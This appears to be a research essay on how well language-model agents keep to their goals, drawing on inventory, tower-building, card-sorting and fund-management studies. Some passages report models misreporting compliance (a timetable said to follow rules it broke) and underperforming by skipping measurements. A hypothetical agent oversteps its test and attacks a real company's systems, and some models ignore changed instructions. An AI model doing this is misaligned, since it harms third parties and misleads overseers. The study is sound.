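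### What a correct diagnosis is worth

An agent that loses money may have misread the situation or responded to it badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) estimate the cost of responding badly. Their agents spend 26 weeks ordering stock for an electronics importer. Six hidden conditions affect costs, including congestion at the port and the health of a supplier, and the agent sees only indirect signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week the agent must explain its order in writing, and another model records which problems it mentions.

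Two computer policies provide the scale. The cheaper one to design orders up to a fixed level and ignores all the warning signs. The other receives the same weekly information as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the action that costs least on average. The agent's skill score is

skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of agent) / (cost of simple policy − cost of informed policy)

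In one game the simple policy cost $9,101, the informed policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model saved $562 of the $2,169 that the warning signs were worth, for a score of 0.26. Earlier tests often used a reference policy that could see the hidden conditions, so an agent might have fallen short only because it lacked information.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill score | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
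|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models detected about the same number of problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse overall than a policy that detects nothing. The last column doesn't explain why. Grok had the fewest shortages in diagnosed weeks and still lost money, apparently because it paid too much to prevent them. Shortages were also more common in the weeks that models diagnosed correctly than in the weeks they missed, since serious problems are easier to detect but harder to get through without a shortage.

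In individual games, models correctly identified a disruption but then responded too weakly or too strongly. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed congestion at the port, then stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units on the way, even though they were stuck in that congestion. DeepSeek identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, and responded with air freight, a four-week price lock and far more stock than it could sell.

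These look like failures of planning more than of goal maintenance, since both models were still trying to keep costs down. A sensible response to a problem depends on how long it will probably last, as well as on what it is. As Deb and Krishnan acknowledge, the informed policy had the exact probabilities, whereas the models had only a description in words. DeepSeek may have overreacted because it expected a longer closure. So the score separates noticing a problem from everything that comes after, much of which is competence.

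### Measuring effort against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to take competence out of the measurement. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal it has received:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

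In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%, so it should measure each block several times and average the results. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures accurately enough, when measuring is its only job, to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A less accurate model might average only 16 centimetres and still score 1, if its accuracy allowed nothing higher.

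Most of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't bring it up to its own standard.

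This method serves the same purpose as controlling for fluid intelligence in the studies of frontal patients. Roca and colleagues asked whether patients did worse on the Hotel task than other people with the same fluid intelligence. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a model does worse on a task than its performance on the parts would predict. Their comparison is more specific, because the ability to measure blocks is more closely related to building towers than solving geometric puzzles is to sorting coins.

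It has a similar weakness, though, because the remainder includes whatever the prediction leaves out. For a patient that might be slow reading, and for a model it might be the skill of combining several steps, which none of the separate tests requires. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, which makes a lack of that skill a less likely explanation. The score can also be too high, because a model that is careless even when its only task is to measure will appear less able than it is.

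The models ranked in roughly the same order across four such tasks, unlike the patients in Smith's study, who could do badly on one lifelike task and well on another. This is some evidence for a general trait, but all four tasks used the same blocks and shared several steps. A low score also does not show that a model lacks goals. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that measures only once may be putting brevity and speed ahead of the tower.

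### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A model with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one that has lost its way should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical formula to tell the two apart:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent has to set a room to 20 degrees, and its four attempts give 20, 22, 24 and 22. The average is 22, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The attempts differ from their own average by −2, 0, 2 and 0, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. The total error is 4 + 2 = 6, which equals the average squared distance from 20. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 2/6, or 33%.

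A better agent sets the room to 19, 22, 20 and 21. Its settings average 20.5, with a squared bias of 0.25, a variance of 1.25 and a total error of 1.5. Its incoherence has risen to 83%, although it is more accurate and less erratic than the first agent. Incoherence can therefore rise simply because consistent errors have shrunk faster than scattered ones.

The researchers asked models each question at least 30 times, in tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was true even for repeated attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger versions of Qwen3 were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. The larger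 models made fewer errors on both.

Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't average the effects of repeated actions such as sending an email.

The evidence from Hägele and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Bias, or consistent error, on an exam usually reflects a false belief, such as one that leads to the same wrong answer about chemistry every time, and has little to do with goals. Variance, or inconsistency, doesn't prove that a goal is missing either, because an agent that wants money may get it in a different way each time. A wrong goal can also produce very consistent errors. Langosco's coin game rewarded the network for reaching the coin,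 as intended, but the network learned a different goal and repeatedly ran past the coin, so its errors were nearly all bias. A badly specified objective could have a similar effect. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which they thought the training objective matched the intended one, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate in capable models if the two differed.

### Card sorting for language models

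*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a card-sorting task that neurologists use, in which the sorting rule changes after ten correct answers in a row. When the models had to answer at once, they completed an average of at most 0.5 runs of ten in 64 trials. When they read descriptions of the cards and reasoned step by step, they averaged between 4.6 and 5.0 runs, compared with 4.7 for 30 healthy people. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain this, because the models did about as well on a disguised version about alien planets.

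The test also counts how often a test-taker loses a rule after following it correctly at least five times, which is a limited measure of goal maintenance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never lost a rule this way when it reasoned, and healthy people did so 0.1 times on average. GPT-4o also averaged 0.1 when it read descriptions of the cards, but 1.1 when it saw pictures of them. Difficulty in seeing the cards can by itself produce what looks like a lapse of control.

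de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, prevented six open models from reasoning, since the human versions of their tests demand quick reactions. The models sorted between 27% and 44% of cards correctly, against 70% to 80% for people, and they got worse as the test went on. They also had trouble responding to the middle letter of a string when the letters around it called for a different response. Yet they could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. This is a striking dissociation between storing information and using it, but the same kind of model can lose much of the deficit when it writes out its reasoning. A person who talks himself through a task similarly keeps the rule in view.

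Card sorting is a poor test of goal maintenance, because low fluid intelligence accounted for most of frontal patients' difficulty with it. Fluid intelligence hardly predicts performance on the Hotel task, so an adaptation of that task would better test whether an agent can leave one absorbing job for the next.

### Does practice at long tasks help?

If goal maintenance is a general ability, training it in one kind of work should improve performance in others. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports an August experiment at Surge AI, a company that produces training data. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long office tasks, such as reviewing a company's software subscriptions. None of the tasks involved programming, but the model's success rate on a demanding programming test rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

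The researchers attribute the gain to four habits: choosing sensible intermediate goals, keeping track of the situation, checking results, and goal stability, which means still following the overall requirements while working on a detail. In one task, every university course in a timetable had to be at second-year level. The original model stated the rule and correctly excluded a statistics course for breaking it. Later, while fixing an overcrowded term, it added that same course and reported that the timetable followed all the rules. The trained model kept to the rule. The original model's failure is as close to the patients' goal neglect as anything in the research on models, because it broke a rule it had already stated and applied.

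Goal stability has the weakest support of the four. The share of programming attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, which shows that checking improved, but Ritchie and colleagues had no such measure of goal stability and relied on individual cases. They drew these from 103 tasks that the original model had failed and the trained one had passed, which excludes any task in which training made the model lose its goal. The training also began with 3,000 successful examples from another model, Kimi K2.6, so Qwen may have partly copied Kimi's working habits. The study covered only one model and one training run.

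Agents can now finish longer tasks, which is broader evidence that they have become better at keeping to their goals. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Menon and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues, who found in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A model's time horizon gives an upper limit on how often it loses its goals, although it doesn't separate lost goals from failures of skill. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate per hour of human work. A model that completes half of its one-hour tasks then has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, from any cause. One that completes half of its ten-hour tasks has only about a 7% chance (1 − 0.5^(1/10)). Even if every failure were a lost goal, each model would lose its goals no more often than this. The limit is rough because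 the real failure rate may not be constant.

Goal maintenance seems to have improved along with competence, at least for the main goal of a task. The change from models that drifted in 2025 to models that held steady in 2026 supports this, although the more capable models of 2025 were sometimes more easily swayed. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the weaker models may have failed mostly for lack of skill. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from better understanding of what the instructions require, as it did for GPT-5-mini.

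### Too little persistence or too much?

An agent that sticks to its task can do harm that one that drifts from it would not. Suppose an agent is taking a security test. Its instructions say that the systems it has to attack are simulated, but a set-up mistake has connected it to the internet. If it discounts signs that its surroundings are real and carries on, it may break into a real company's systems while trying to do what its instructions asked.

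This agent would keep its goal but fail at another part of goal-directed control, updating its behaviour when the situation turns out to differ from the one in its instructions. The people running the test would supply the goal, and pursuing it would be fine in a simulation, so the case fits neither goal drift nor goal misgeneralization. The agent somewhat resembles Baddeley's patient, who kept cutting the string after someone pointed out his mistake, although he, unlike the agent, had been explicitly told not to cut.

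Longer time horizons therefore do not guarantee safety. The measure rewards finishing the task, so an agent could score well while ignoring every sign that it should stop.

Language model agents differ in how readily they drop a goal when their instructions change, so developers have not simply made them too persistent. Menon and colleagues had models manage a fund for profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, though Claude usually switched when it could reason first.

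Qwen3-235B, which looks stubborn here, was also one of the models that picked up GPT-4o mini's drift. In both experiments it continued the behaviour already in the record and gave too little weight to the instructions at the top. This made it look weak-willed when the record was wrong and stubborn when the instructions changed. Nobody announced the change, so the model may not have detected it. Even a person who reread his instructions and found them different might assume he had misremembered them.

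Menon and colleagues warn that agents that hold on to their goals more firmly may also be harder to correct, but this depends on where the goals come from. GPT-5.1 resisted the emails and the inherited record, and it also changed its behavior when its instructions changed, so an agent can resist drift and stay open to correction if it does both by following its current instructions. The same might not be true of a goal that training had built into the weights. These experiments don't test for such a goal because they put every goal in writing.

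They also provide little evidence about the goals that matter most for safety, which are often limits on how an agent may do its task. The man at the water fountain could have passed a test of whether he remembered his errands. Researchers could give agents a long job with a standing limit, such as leaving certain files alone, and make the job harder to finish without breaking that limit. They would separately record how often the agent finishes and how often it respects the limit as the job gets longer. If more capable agents finished more often but respected the limit less often, agents would be getting better at holding on to their tasks but worse at keeping the conditions attached to them.
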